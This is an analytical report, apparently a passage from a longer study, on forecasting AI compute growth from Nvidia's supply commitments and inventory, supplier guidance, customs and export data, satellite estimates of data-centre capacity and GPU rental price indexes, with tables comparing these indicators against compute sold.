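Nvidia's supply commitments are agreements to buy components and manufacturing capacity, chiefly memory. The table compares them with Nvidia's cost of goods sold in the same quarter. The 2025 figures come from Nvidia's commentary on its accounts, carried by Boardroom Alpha, and from the growth rate in Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. The 2026 figures come from Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

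| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of that quarter's sales | Quarters of cost covered | Revenue in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about $31 billion | $12.9 billion | 2.4 | $57.0 billion |
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 | $68.1 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 | $96.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 | $115.8 billion |
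| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 | $130 billion (guidance) |

Nvidia's purchase commitments grew ninefold between July 2025 and July 2026, while revenue in the following quarter only doubled. Most of the difference is because Nvidia now orders much further ahead, but higher memory prices probably also contribute. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, and higher prices for the same amount of memory would raise the total without adding any chips.

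The delivery schedule is more useful than the total. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from February 2027 to January 2028.

| Due in | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Later | $12 billion | $26 billion |

Nearly all of the new commitments fall in fiscal 2028. Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow 75% that year, from about $424 billion to $741 billion, with a gross margin of 72% to 73%. Its costs would then be $200–208 billion, about the same as its $203 billion of commitments for the year as of October. In July, its commitments for the year covered only about half the likely cost of the 70% growth it forecast in August. The comparison is approximate because some parts bought in fiscal 2028 will go into chips sold the year after.

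The agreement between Nvidia's purchase commitments and its August forecast is only weak evidence for either. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, called the forecast a "supply-constrained outlook", according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call. Nvidia appears to have based the forecast on the parts it could get, which would mean both figures come from the same supply plan.

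Nvidia's customers are much less firmly committed than Nvidia is. The company reports future revenue only from contracts longer than a year. That came to $3.2 billion in July, and customers had already paid nearly all of it. The figure excludes shorter purchase orders, which may be very large. Still, Nvidia's $279 billion of commitments mostly reflects what it expects to sell.

### Inventory by stage

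Inventory shows parts closer to the point of sale. Nvidia divides it into three stages:

| Stage | January 2026 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | +198% |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | +52% |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | −22% |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | +48% |

Falling stocks of finished goods and rising stocks of parts are what a shortage would produce, because Nvidia sells chips as soon as they are ready and buys components early. In a glut, finished goods would pile up. (Some of the January stock was probably H200s for China, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on excess H200s and related purchases in the first half of the year, so not all of the fall came from strong sales.)

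Epoch AI assumes that finished goods and nearly finished chips sell within about one quarter. Work in process was 52% higher in July than in January, and revenue in the following quarter was 42% higher, which fits that assumption. Total inventory has been a less reliable guide. It grew 32% in the quarter to October 2025 and 8% in the next one, yet revenue grew about 20% in the quarter after each.

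### Forecasts a year or more ahead

Long-range statements can sound exact while leaving the period unclear. In November 2025 Nvidia's executives cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips. Fortune (2025) took this to cover the next 14 months, but on Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the period ran from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. If Nvidia meets its current guidance, its data-centre revenue, counted by fiscal year, will be about $415 billion over Fortune's period and about $585 billion over Kress's. The $500 billion figure would then be about 20% too high for Fortune's period and about 15% too low for Kress's. Kress's period is the right one to use, and some of the $585 billion was for older chips, so the forecast was probably a little too low.

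In August 2026 Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead, predicting that revenue would grow 70% in fiscal 2028. Analysts had expected 44%, to roughly $570 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Nvidia raised its forecast to 75% in November. Revenue is on course to grow 96% in fiscal 2027, so growth would still slow. Part of the 75% will come from higher prices, which Nvidia plans to introduce in fiscal 2028 after absorbing its suppliers' increases this year. If prices rose by 10%, the volume of hardware would grow by 59%.

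Reaching the forecast $741 billion from a 13-week rate of $121 billion would take growth of about 18% a quarter throughout fiscal 2028. By Nvidia's own numbers, then, the slowdown implied by the weak January guidance is temporary.

Broadcom's outlook also implies uneven growth. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects AI chip revenue to double to $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and again to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. (The company also raised its fiscal 2026 forecast from $56 billion to $58 billion. CRN calls this total revenue, but Broadcom will take in more than that in two quarters, so it must be AI revenue.) Starting from $21.7 billion a quarter, revenue would need to grow only 11% to 12% a quarter to reach the 2027 figure, then about 23% a quarter to reach the 2028 figure. The 2027 figure is probably low, though growth could slow and then surge. Tan said that Broadcom could "ship significantly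 more" and that he had held the forecast down because customers might not be able to install the chips in time.

In April 2024, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow about 50% a year for five years. It changed the rate to a mid-40s percentage in January 2025, and to the mid-to-high 50s for 2024 to 2029 in January 2026. The 2025 rate was lower but implied more revenue, because TSMC had moved the starting point to 2024, a year in which its accelerator revenue more than tripled. If revenue grew 57% a year and compute per packaging wafer kept rising 1.5-fold a year, as it did in 2025, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, close to the recent trend. None of the five-year periods has ended, so these forecasts can't yet be checked against results.

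TSMC's forecasts for its total sales are easier to check. Each January it forecasts the year's growth in US dollars, and each time the forecast has been too low. For 2024 it forecast growth in the low-to-mid 20s percent, and sales grew 30%. For 2025 it forecast about 25%, and sales grew 36%. For 2026 it first forecast close to 30%, then raised that to slightly more than 40% by July and 44% in October, Focus Taiwan reports. The gap between the January forecast and the latest figure for each year has widened from roughly 7 points to 11 and then 14. TSMC's guidance for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies growth of 58% on a year earlier, up from 41% in the third quarter. Sales growth is accelerating, although total sales include chips for phones and PCs.

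### Orders in gigawatts

Some AI companies now measure their chip orders by the electrical power of the data centres that will hold them. According to CRN, Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPU v7s to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027, with perhaps another 10 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI is expected to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its own chip, Jalapeno, in 2027, and more than 5 gigawatts when the next generation is included.

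Converting gigawatts to compute requires knowing how much power each chip uses, including its share of cooling and networking. Anthropic's gigawatt for 2026 and its million TPU v7s seem to be the same purchase. That would be 1 kilowatt per chip, or about 2.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per chip, the million chips cost $12 billion. This is consistent with Tan's figures of $350 billion of AI chips for about 30 gigawatts, or $11.7 billion per gigawatt.

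The TPU 8i is harder to convert. If it also uses 1 kilowatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts for 2027 would be about 13 million H100-equivalents, but at 1.5 kilowatts it would be under 9 million. The difference is nearly half of what the whole industry probably sold in the third quarter of 2026.

The timing of gigawatt orders is also unclear. Tan is confident of shipping the $350 billion of chips within two years, but said this "doesn't necessarily mean all 30 gigawatts need to have been deployed" by then. Construction delays or memory shortages could leave shipped chips idle. Forecasters who treat a gigawatt target as running compute will therefore tend to predict growth too early.

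### Who is behind the orders

Tan told investors that most demand for AI computing comes from a "concentrated group" of companies that build frontier models, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic account for about two-thirds of Broadcom's 30 gigawatts. Broadcom has arranged for the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for the two companies by the end of 2028. So far it has closed one tranche of $35 billion, for Anthropic's first gigawatt. At that rate, financing 20 gigawatts would take $700 billion.

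Nvidia's customer concentration is harder to measure. One direct customer provided 16% of its revenue in the July quarter, but direct customers include server makers that build for other companies. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", presumably OpenAI, also contributes a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's plans therefore support orders at Nvidia, Broadcom and several cloud companies. If OpenAI ran short of money, those orders could fall together, and a forecaster who had counted them as separate evidence of demand would be badly wrong.

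Nvidia finances some of its own customers. By July 2026 it held $99 billion of equity investments and had promised $25 billion more, partly to AI model makers. It had also agreed to rent $36 billion of computing from cloud companies that buy its hardware, a commitment that shrinks as other customers take the capacity. In August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a 4.25-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI will use in Ohio. In return, the site will run almost entirely on Nvidia hardware.

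Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia's money can return to it as revenue. For a forecast of compute, the source of the money matters less than whether factories make the chips, because a chip adds the same compute whoever paid for it. But supplier finance can keep orders rising after customers' own funds have run out, so a downturn could come later and be steeper. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia has made no payments on its guarantees so far, but the Ohio guarantees don't start until its fiscal 2029, so the lack of payments shows very little.

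Payment times are a better early warning. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, equal to 60 days of sales, up from 51 days in January. Nvidia attributes the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements with creditworthy customers. Some evidence points the other way, as advance payments from customers rose from $0.2 billion to $2.8 billion over the same six months.

Orders can also fall through. Kress said in November 2025 that sizable purchase orders from China "never materialized", according to call notes that Climateer Invest (2025) republished, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of its own supply agreements before it places firm orders. When it can't cancel purchases it no longer needs, it records a charge, such as the $4.5 billion for the H20 in early 2025. In July 2026 it had set aside $2.1 billion for purchases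 it no longer expected to need, less than 1% of its commitments and down from $2.7 billion in January. This reserve would jump if demand fell, but it would probably confirm a slowdown rather than predict it, since the H20 charge came in the same quarter as the export controls.

### Order books on the five tests

Quarterly guidance does well on most of the tests. Nvidia and Broadcom, which together supply more than four-fifths of AI compute, publish it seven to eleven weeks before the quarter ends and several months before Epoch AI publishes its estimates. Its bias has been small and always in the same direction. The weak point is converting dollars to compute, especially when a new chip generation arrives. Guidance also covers only one quarter. An inflection has to last four quarters, so a single weak forecast, like Nvidia's for the January quarter, can't establish one.

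Purchase commitments extend much further ahead than supplier guidance, but only Nvidia's are large and detailed enough to follow, and their total can more than double in a quarter for reasons that have little to do with output. The most informative measure compares the commitments due in the next fiscal year with the cost of the revenue Nvidia forecasts. In October 2026, the commitments fully covered that cost. If coverage fell well below that level while Nvidia kept its forecast, it would suggest that the company had started to doubt the forecast.

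Multi-year revenue targets and gigawatt orders give the longest lead time but are the least reliable. They are useful mainly when a company changes them. TSMC, Nvidia and Broadcom all raised forecasts in the second half of 2026, which makes a sharp slowdown in early 2027 less likely. But all three sell to the same few buyers, so their revisions are little more than one piece of evidence.

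## Independent observation: customs records, data-centre construction and rental prices

Accelerators can be tracked without relying on the accounts of the companies that make or buy them. Customs offices record the servers that cross borders, satellites photograph the data centres that house them, and cloud marketplaces list the prices for renting accelerators. These records appear at different stages of a chip's life, so only some could come early enough to forecast compute sold.

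### Customs records

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports database, launched in October 2026, estimates where the world's AI chips have gone by combining customs records with data on domestic production. The production data covers chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei sells inside China. The database estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

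Customs records give the type and value of goods but not their computing power, so anyone using them first has to identify the accelerators. That is difficult because most international trade data use broad product codes, and the one for integrated circuits mixes AI chips with others (Federal Reserve, 2026). The US has a much finer code for GPUs, but imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production at TSMC would suggest, probably because most accelerators arrive already mounted in servers and are counted as servers.

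Servers are also hard to trace to their destination, because many go from Taiwan to Mexico and on to the United States. A forecaster who added Taiwan's exports to Mexico's would count these servers twice. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). If the 2026 imports all held B300s and, like H100 servers, cost 38% more than their GPUs, they would provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

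Subtracting each country's exports from its imports avoids this, but only if trading partners' records agree. Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. After allowing for the cost of other server parts, that would be only about 90,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Most smuggling therefore doesn't show up in this comparison.

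The median estimate of the compute smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a third of China's compute but only 3% of what companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's sales already include those chips.

Location is also a poor guide to who uses a chip. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from renting chips in other countries. A US rule of 16 November requires licences for such rentals, and for shipping advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US. Recorded imports in those five countries could fall sharply over the next few months even if global compute sales do not change.

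Dollar values are also hard to interpret because servers enter the US at a price that includes Nvidia's profit, as Epoch AI notes, so a price rise looks the same as more hardware. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to identify the detailed US import codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. Imports of those goods rose 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports rose 3%. Compute sold rose roughly elevenfold over the same two years. The gap is large partly because Waugh's category is broad and partly because newer chips provide much more compute per dollar.

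Broad import data also lagged compute sales. Waugh finds that AI-related imports began to pull away from other imports in early 2024. Compute sales had already more than doubled in a single quarter in spring 2023, so the import data showed the largest inflection on record about three quarters late. A narrower series covering only servers should do better, but it would probably still coincide with sales or trail them slightly, since a server may cross its last border after Nvidia has booked the sale.

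### Monthly sales and exports

Taiwanese sales data arrive much faster, because securities law requires every listed company to publish its monthly sales by the 10th of the following month. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* calls these figures the best leading indicator of global demand. TSMC's figure is the most closely watched. The table uses TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) and, for the last two months, The Tribune's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026).

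| Month of 2026 | TSMC sales (NT$ billion) | Change on previous month | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 411 | −1% | +18% |
| May | 417 | +2% | +30% |
| June | 443 | +6% | +68% |
| July | 468 | +6% | +45% |
| August | 515 | +10% | +53% |
| September | 512 | −1% | +55% |
| October | 587 | +15% | +60% |

Headlines usually quote annual growth (the last column), which is the least useful figure. It nearly quadrupled between April and June, although monthly sales rose only 8%. Most of the jump came from a fall in sales the year before. TSMC's *2025 Monthly Revenue* (2025) shows an 18% drop from May to June 2025. Three-month totals are steadier. Sales from August to October were 22% higher than from May to July, which were 16% higher than from February to April.

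TSMC reports these sales in Taiwan dollars, while its customers mostly think in US dollars. Its third-quarter revenue rose 51% year on year in Taiwan dollars and 41% in US dollars, so the exchange rate added about ten points. In 2025 the exchange rate instead lowered growth in Taiwan dollars, to 32% compared with 36% in US dollars.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how closely TSMC's monthly sales track sales of AI chips. TSMC's sales may lead chip sales because about ten weeks pass between finishing a die and selling the chip. Wafers sold in mid-October would appear in TSMC's figures on 10 November and in finished accelerators around Christmas, giving about six weeks' warning.

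The record from 2025 suggests that TSMC's monthly revenue is a poor guide to growth in AI compute. Its year-on-year growth fell from 48% in April to 17% in October, which looked like the start of a marked slowdown. Judging by the full-year gap between growth in Taiwan dollars and in US dollars, exchange rates explain only a few percentage points of that fall. Yet the amount of AI compute sold kept growing about 2.5-fold a year into 2026. TSMC's growth then picked up strongly in 2026, when Epoch AI found, if anything, weak evidence that compute growth was slowing. TSMC's sales of chips for phones and ordinary processors probably explain much of the mismatch.

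Full production lines weaken the signal further. An analyst quoted by the Star-Telegram noted that TSMC's sales for April to June had come in above the top of its own guidance, and put this down to supply running out at 3 nanometres more than to a jump in demand. When TSMC has sold every wafer, its monthly sales show how much it can make and what it charges. (June's figure also came out only about a week before the full quarterly results, so most of the gain in speed comes from April and May.)

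National export figures are almost as quick, coming out about nine days after the month ends. Taiwan's exports reached $96.8 billion in October 2026, up 58.9% on a year earlier, with servers and graphics cards both at record highs, according to UDN's *10月出口創紀錄寫5大亮點 連36紅為史上最長成長週期*. The category that contains them grew 72.9%. Servers leave Taiwan close to the time Nvidia books the sale, so these figures measure current sales rather than predict future ones.

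Taiwan's monthly export growth is a noisy indicator, though. Exports rose 60.9% in the year to September 2026, far above the 34% forecast by Meekita Gupta of Pantheon Macroeconomics. The Standard's *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand* (2026) reports that she attributed the miss to a sharp fall in server shipments in September 2025, which lowered the base for comparison. That fall was a misleading warning, because Taiwan's exports hit a record the following month. Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan's October exports hit record $61.8 bn, surge 49.7% on AI boom* (2025) reported that new graphics cards were the main reason for the growth in shipments to the US. Revisions are small by comparison. The latest growth rate implies that Taiwan has since cut its October 2025 figure from $61.8 billion to about $60.9 billion.

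South Korea's export data is in principle the best of the monthly series. It is published first, on the first day of the next month, and the country's main chip export is memory, which goes into an accelerator about eight weeks before the accelerator is sold. Chip exports rose 264.9% in the year to November 2026, to $62.98 billion (The Straits Times, *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom*, 2026). However, the trade ministry credited higher memory prices as well as demand (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, 2026), and the figures do not separate HBM from other chips or price from volume (Soha, *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc*, 2026).

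A rough calculation suggests that HBM explains little of the rise in South Korea's chip exports. In November 2025 the country exported about $17.3 billion of chips. The HBM market was then worth about $3.7 billion a month, and the two Korean suppliers had nearly 80% of it, or about $3 billion. If their HBM sales had since quadrupled and all been exported, HBM would account for about $9 billion of the $45.7 billion increase. The rest would be ordinary memory and other chips, much of it at higher prices.

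Oxford Economics (2026) tracks chip exports from five Asian economies by both value and volume to account for price changes. In March 2026 value rose 80.7% and volume 28.3%, so the average price rose about 41%. The volume series is more useful for forecasting, but it counts memory chips for fridges together with accelerators, and it doesn't measure how much more this year's accelerators can do than last year's.

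Adding the national export figures together can count the same hardware more than once. South Korea became Taiwan's largest source of imports in October 2026, which Taiwan's finance ministry attributed to soaring demand and prices for memory. An HBM stack can therefore count as a Korean export, then as part of a Taiwanese one, and again when Mexico ships the server.

### Data centres from satellite images

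Data centres are harder to hide than chips and take longer to build. Epoch AI finds candidate sites in company announcements, news reports and its older database of GPU clusters, then studies each one with satellite images, permits and sometimes drone or thermal photographs. The images show when builders finish each hall and its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much computing hardware a hall can hold. Epoch AI uses this to estimate IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. When it knows the number and type of chips, it instead multiplies the number by the server power per chip, which is more reliable but seldom possible.

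Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, to get three more cooling arrays like those beside its first two buildings. Together with structures already under construction, these would add about 540 megawatts of cooling, for a total of about 1,390 megawatts. Mobile coolers could cover the rest of the 1,500 megawatts that Epoch AI thinks the site's power equipment will support.

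Colossus 2 was the largest operating site in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. By November it had not grown, and the New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is far from certain. Colossus 2 probably still has more 8-bit compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's total, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

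That figure allows a small test of construction schedules as forecasts. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. With a few weeks of the year left, the prediction seems to have been right about the leader and about 17% too high on its size. That is good for a forecast made roughly a year ahead in a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, but it covers only one site, which Epoch AI had already singled out as exceptional.

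The compute of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Epoch AI's list of record holders starts with a Google site at 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the growth in compute sold. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than compute because chips now do more arithmetic per watt. Companies are concentrating compute in bigger sites, so a forecast based on the largest site would overestimate growth across the industry.

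Current plans for the largest sites look slower than the past trend:

| Site | IT power in November 2026 | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

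Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be finished in the second quarter of 2028, about 18 months after the November ranking, at 2.2 times the current record. At the old pace, the record would have grown about 3.5-fold by then. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and its *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies could still start a campus in early 2027 that beats Wisconsin in 2028. The list is probably close to complete for the next twelve months and increasingly incomplete after that.

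The schedules are informative for late 2027. Colossus 2's power should grow by about 60%, and Epoch AI projects that its compute will grow by a little under 60%, to 1.82 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI therefore seems to assume that the new chips will be about as efficient as the ones already there. If SpaceX fills the new halls with Rubin chips, the same megawatts will provide more compute.

In these projections, power is more reliable than compute. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a slight rise in Horinger's projected power, from 346 to 351 megawatts, and a 16% cut in its projected compute, from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The building had barely changed, but Epoch AI had revised which Huawei chips it expected inside.

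The main limit on estimating total compute by adding up sites is incomplete coverage. The five planned sites in the table come to 9.1 gigawatts. At Colossus 2's planned density, they would hold about 11 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the industry would have sold in the third quarter of 2026 alone if it stayed on trend. Most compute is at smaller sites. Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, and it generally leaves out US sites that will use less than about 100 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used the database's predecessor, which held only 10–20% of existing capacity.

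A database's total can rise simply because it covers more of the world's compute. If coverage went from 20% to 44% in a year when nobody built anything, the total would rise 2.2-fold, close to the real annual growth in compute. Forecasters should therefore compare the same sites over time or divide the total by the estimated coverage.

### Chips delivered and chips running

Data-centre construction starts can lead sales of AI compute by a year or more. Finished halls come too late to forecast sales, because by then the owner has usually ordered the chips and may already have them, but they do show how much of the compute already sold can run.

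A one-quarter delay in data-centre construction can substantially reduce running compute. Suppose chips normally start running one quarter after their sale and the installed total grows 26% a quarter. If late buildings stretch this to two quarters, running compute doesn't grow for one quarter, then stays about a fifth below where it would have been.

Sources disagree on whether chips are now waiting to be installed. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued in May that chip production had become the binding constraint on the build-out, in which case chips shouldn't wait long. But leased capacity arrived late and held down Microsoft's spending in the third quarter, and Hock Tan said Broadcom's customers might not be able to install more chips in time. Both accounts can be true, since a company may be short of chips in one place and of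 powered buildings in another.

With full satellite coverage, subtracting the compute in working data centres from the compute sold would show how much is not in use. Epoch AI's data covers only 44% of the compute sold, and the other 56% may be running in buildings it doesn't track or sitting in warehouses. IT power is also a capacity figure, so it shows how much power a site could draw rather than its actual use.

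ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the only attempt to estimate a country's chip stock from the workloads it runs. It adds up China's AI workloads and finds that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online, which gives a total of 2.8 million. A colleague's separate count of the chips gave 2.7 million. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give between 1.9 and 5.6 million. There appears to be no comparable published figure for US chips that are idle for lack of power or buildings.

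### Rental prices

Companies that don't own accelerators rent them by the hour, and several firms now publish indexes of the price. SemiAnalysis's indexes are among the better documented. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly averages for three Nvidia chips (the A100, H100 and B200), based on prices from large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces, and on surveys of contract prices. The weighting is meant to stop the index from jumping when a seller enters or leaves.

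The Silicon Data H100 Rental Index has the longest public record for this period. It fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). By late May 2026 it had risen to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* (2026), an anonymous guide and so a weak source. SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts also rose. In early 2026, its *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% price increase and linked it to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open ones.

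The fall in GPU rental prices in 2025 misled people. In an article that December, Crosley interpreted it as supply catching up with demand and reported a 64% price collapse from a peak of $8, which Silicon Data's index doesn't show for late 2024. Within about four months, SemiAnalysis described a run on GPUs.

Compute sold more than doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, while the rental price index fell 23%. Both can happen at once because rents depend on how fast demand grows relative to the stock of chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year and demand at the old price doubles, rents fall. If demand triples instead, rents rise, although compute has still grown 2.5-fold. Rents would also rise if demand kept doubling and growth in the stock slowed to 1.8-fold. Rising rents are therefore compatible with faster, steady or slower growth in compute, and a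 forecaster can't distinguish between these from the price alone.

Rental prices are good evidence of scarcity, especially for older chips. Axios' *Everything is chips now* (2026) notes that computing power normally gets cheaper over time, but that shortages had pushed up prices even for older chips. If B200s were freely available at $5 an hour, an H100 would be worth about $2 an hour to a buyer who needed only arithmetic speed. An H100 rental price of $2.64 an hour, up from a year earlier, suggests that some buyers can't get B200s in the amount or for the period they want.

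The scarcity extends to last generation's chips but not to older ones. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices for 17 models in three groups. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, probably more because the mix changed than because of scarcity, since that group includes the B200 and B300, which weren't yet for rent in October 2024.

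The gap in rental prices between GPU generations changes faster than the overall price level. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found that the premium for renting a B200 over an H200 shrank to $0.28 an hour by November 2025, as B200 supply grew quickly, and had widened again to $1.80 by the time of writing. Forecasters could treat a narrow gap as a sign that a new generation has become plentiful, although the evidence covers only one cycle.

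Indexes for the same chip can also disagree. In May 2026 Ornn's H100 index spiked and fell back while Silicon Data's rose slowly, and the two finished a cent apart. Reports of the spike's peak also differ, from $2.94 in LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) to about $3.20 in the anonymous guide. A 10% move in one index over a few weeks is therefore weak evidence.

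Rental prices are published daily or hourly, faster than any other data forecasters have, and they are most useful alongside a measure of supply. Falling rents are not worrying when chip sales are booming, as in 2025, but they would be if factories were struggling to add output, because only weaker demand could then explain them. Rents would probably show that weakness before Nvidia's guidance did. The indexes cover mostly Nvidia chips and miss the accelerators that Google, Meta and others keep for themselves, so a change in those companies' own needs would reach the rental market late. LeoDex reports that the exchange operator ICE and Ornn plan futures contracts on H100 and H200 rents, which would add a public market forecast of scarcity some months ahead.

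## Past forecasts and turning points compared with what happened

Growth in AI compute surged in 2023, and in early 2025 a run of bad news suggested a downturn that never came. These are the two occasions since 2022 when growth changed sharply or seemed about to, and the indicators can be compared against both, as well as over the same months. Several dated forecasts are also old enough to check against what happened.

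### Growth from early 2024 to late 2025

The supply figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which covers eight quarters, starting in early 2024.

| Series | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 | Growth over the seven quarters | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold (H100-equivalents) | 0.92 million | about 4.5 million | 4.9× | 2.5× |
| AI chip designers' spending on components | $3.2 billion | $17.4 billion | 5.4× | 2.6× |
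| HBM market | $2.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 4.5× | 2.4× |
| CoWoS capacity (wafers per quarter) | 52,000 | 198,000 | 3.8× | 2.1× |
| Capital spending of five cloud companies | | | 2.6× | 1.7× |
| TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafer revenue | $7.5 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.4× | 1.7× |

Two of these rows are smoothed. The CoWoS capacity row is a straight line between the midpoints of year-end estimates, and the spending row is Epoch AI's fitted trend of 72% a year, compounded over seven quarters. Epoch AI's January table of chip sales was incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, so the compute figure for that quarter comes from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

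Compute grew almost twice as much as cloud spending. Growth in the HBM market was much closer to growth in compute, but partly by luck. The four main designers' share of HBM rose from about two-thirds to 97%, so their use of it grew about 6.4-fold, faster than the market. Their use also grew faster than compute, because each unit of compute came with roughly 30% more HBM by value. These two changes nearly cancelled out, but they may not do so again.

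Component spending tracked compute most closely, but Epoch AI calculates most of the spending figures from chip sales, so they aren't independent evidence.

The wafer row contains a similar coincidence. TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue rose 5.5-fold, close to the growth in compute, while its 5-nanometre revenue rose only 1.7-fold. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the largest source of new compute in 2025, use the 5-nanometre family. A forecaster who chose the 3-nanometre series because it fitted best would have been tracking mostly phone and laptop chips.

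### Whether any series moved first

A leading indicator has to turn early as well as grow at the right rate. Only the HBM and wafer series can be tested for early turns, because the way the CoWoS and cloud spending rows were constructed makes them smooth. The table shows growth from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Compute sold | HBM market | 3 nm and 5 nm wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | +21% | +40% | +23% |
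| Q3 2024 | +22% | +40% | +12% |
| Q4 2024 | +40% | +53% | +34% |
| Q1 2025 | +43% | −13% | −9% |
| Q2 2025 | +12% | +22% | +22% |
| Q3 2025 | +28% | +20% | +14% |
| Q4 2025 | +22% | +18% | +4% |

(The last compute figure uses Epoch AI's corrected Trainium2 estimates for both quarters. Without the correction it would be 16%.)

HBM and wafer revenue both peaked one quarter before compute did and fell one quarter before it slowed. The correlation between HBM growth in one quarter and compute growth in the next is about 0.8, and for wafer revenue it is about 0.7. Within the same quarter, both correlations are about −0.2. A one-quarter lead also fits the production timetable.

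I'd be tempted to call this a success, but the evidence is thin.

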